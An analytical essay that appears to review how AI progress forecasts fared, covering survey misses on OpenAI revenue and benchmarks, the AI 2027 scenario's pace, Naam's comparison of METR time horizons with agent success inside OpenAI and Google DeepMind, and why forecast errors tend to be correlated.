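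Revenue was the largest miss. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI number from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to grow two- to threefold, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even a threefold rise from the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its own risk ratings in three areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average squared error (the Brier score) was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters.

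The results also had errors. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thought that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. Epoch AI also revised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, which doubled that miss.

Some forecasters publish no probabilities, so their hit rates can't show whether they were well calibrated. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, graded 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A 48% hit rate is about what a forecaster would expect after giving each prediction an even chance, but far below what they would expect after giving each a 90% chance.

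Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive cannot yet be checked against an outcome, but a long run of revisions in one direction suggests a bias, because forecasters who use all their evidence should not be able to predict which way they will next revise a date. Sarma and colleagues found that dates had moved earlier across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. The median date in one survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier in a year, to 2047.

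The best-known model of the early 2020s, Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors*, centered its 2020 forecast for transformative AI on the 2050s, and by 2022 Cotra had moved her median estimate to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the model's premises were largely right but its forecast was about twenty years too late. That judgment compares the forecast with newer ones, which could also be wrong.

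### AI 2027 and the forecasts for 2026

*AI 2027* tells a single detailed story, so its predictions have no ranges to check outcomes against. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo instead measured how fast events were moving compared with the story. Their main estimate, about 65% of the story's pace, is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%, because 7 of the 15 were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule.

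The accuracy of the most relevant prediction, for METR's 80% horizon, depends heavily on the forecast used for comparison. Progress was 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error. The scenario predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

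These grades can change quickly. The valuation received a grade of 44%, but a few months later one of the graders wrote in a comment on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, that it was about on trend. Valuations change mainly when companies raise money, so a grade given between funding rounds can be low and then recover suddenly.

By November 2026, the forecasts that missed were too low instead of too high. *AI 2027* projected that AI would speed up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026, and the AI Futures Project inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's findings at Anthropic. Mowshowitz considered METR's findings to be several months ahead of the scenario. He also noted that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

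Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog on AI forecasting, scored ten of its January forecasts for 2026 five months early. Its forecast for the 50% time horizon already looked clearly too low by early March. The author also thought AI had disproved a prediction that it would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but found the case more ambiguous after checking.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline biases the observed misses toward forecasts that were too slow. A prediction that AI will not do something this year can be proven wrong as soon as AI does it, but a prediction that AI will do it can't be proven wrong until the year ends.

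### Naam's comparison with work inside companies

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that popular forecasts have overshot what AI can do in practice. He compares these forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on the tasks their own staff give to AI agents. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

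Naam compares these figures with a rule of thumb that five points on the ECI correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Horizons calculated with this rule are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario is too high by a factor of more than 100. He adds that the gap widened from June to October.

Part of the gap was expected, because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. If that accounts for a factor of 10, a factor of about 3.3 remains. At 3.6 months per doubling, the full 33-fold gap is a delay of 18 months, and the remaining 3.3-fold gap is a delay of six months. A gap of constant size would push back the forecast dates without changing the growth rate. A growing gap would be a much more serious problem for the forecasts because it would also lower the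 growth rate.

Whether it is growing depends on the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of 4 to 8 hours from 13% to 35%. Fitting a curve of METR's form through the two figures for each month gives these horizons:

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 2.6-fold |
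| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

METR's 3.6-month doubling time implies 3.9-fold growth over seven months. The 50% horizon grew more slowly, with a doubling time of about five months, and the 80% horizon hardly grew. The calculation is rough because each curve is based on only two points. The 80% figures are also extrapolated to tasks much shorter than the tasks behind those points.

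Requests that no agent could complete would lower the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible as written, and success on the rest follows METR's curve with a slope of 1, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. The impossible tasks then cut its 80% horizon by 75% and its 50% horizon by only 30%. Naam adjusted for such requests, but nobody knows exactly how common they are.

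The mix of tasks can also change. OpenAI warned that staff may have given agents different work as the models improved, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Suppose that in March half the tasks were routine and half were hard, and agents succeeded on 40% of the routine tasks and 10% of the hard ones, for an average of 25%. By October they succeed on 80% of routine tasks and 40% of hard ones. With the same mix, the average would be 60%. If staff have responded by assigning 80% hard tasks, the average is 48%, which understates the agents' progress.

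OpenAI's staff also value the agents more than a 16-minute horizon suggests. When staff were asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, their median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. An agent that fails half the time can still be useful to a researcher who checks its work.

Other evidence supports Naam. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs but in only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models, so one benchmark trend cannot describe their performance on both tasks.

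METR has always said that its horizons do not carry over directly to ordinary jobs, so Naam's comparison does not show that METR's trend was wrong. The comparison does count against anyone who read the trend as a forecast about jobs, or who used it to predict when research would be automated without allowing for that gap.

### Why forecasts miss together

Forecasts for the same period tend to be wrong for the same reasons. Reasoning models raised scores on mathematics, coding and science tests at about the same time, so forecasters who had not expected them guessed too low on all three. Forecasters also share data and read one another's work. The AI Digest's respondents and the *AI 2027* team both overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified in 2025.

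If n outcomes each have a correlation of ρ with the others, their average carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, five outcomes are worth 1.7 independent ones and twenty are worth 1.9. No number of outcomes from that period would be worth more than two.

Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that AI would do as well as it did on all four tests, but this assumes the results were independent. If a single surprise, such as a new training method, was behind all four results, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the four probabilities. That is still a bad miss, though people who make many forecasts will sometimes miss that badly.

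The record covers only four periods, although it includes many more questions. Forecasters were mostly too low for 2021–22, for 2022–25 and for 2026, and had mixed results for 2025 alone. If they were equally likely to be too low or too high in each period, they would have a 31% chance of being too low in at least three of the four. The periods also overlap, as they did in Farmer and Lafond's backtest of 53 technologies.

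When planners rely on several ranges at once and one fails, the others are likely to fail too. The chance that outcomes fall outside all five of a set of 90% ranges is 1 in 100,000 if the ranges are independent, but 1 in 10 if one common cause decides whether they all hold.
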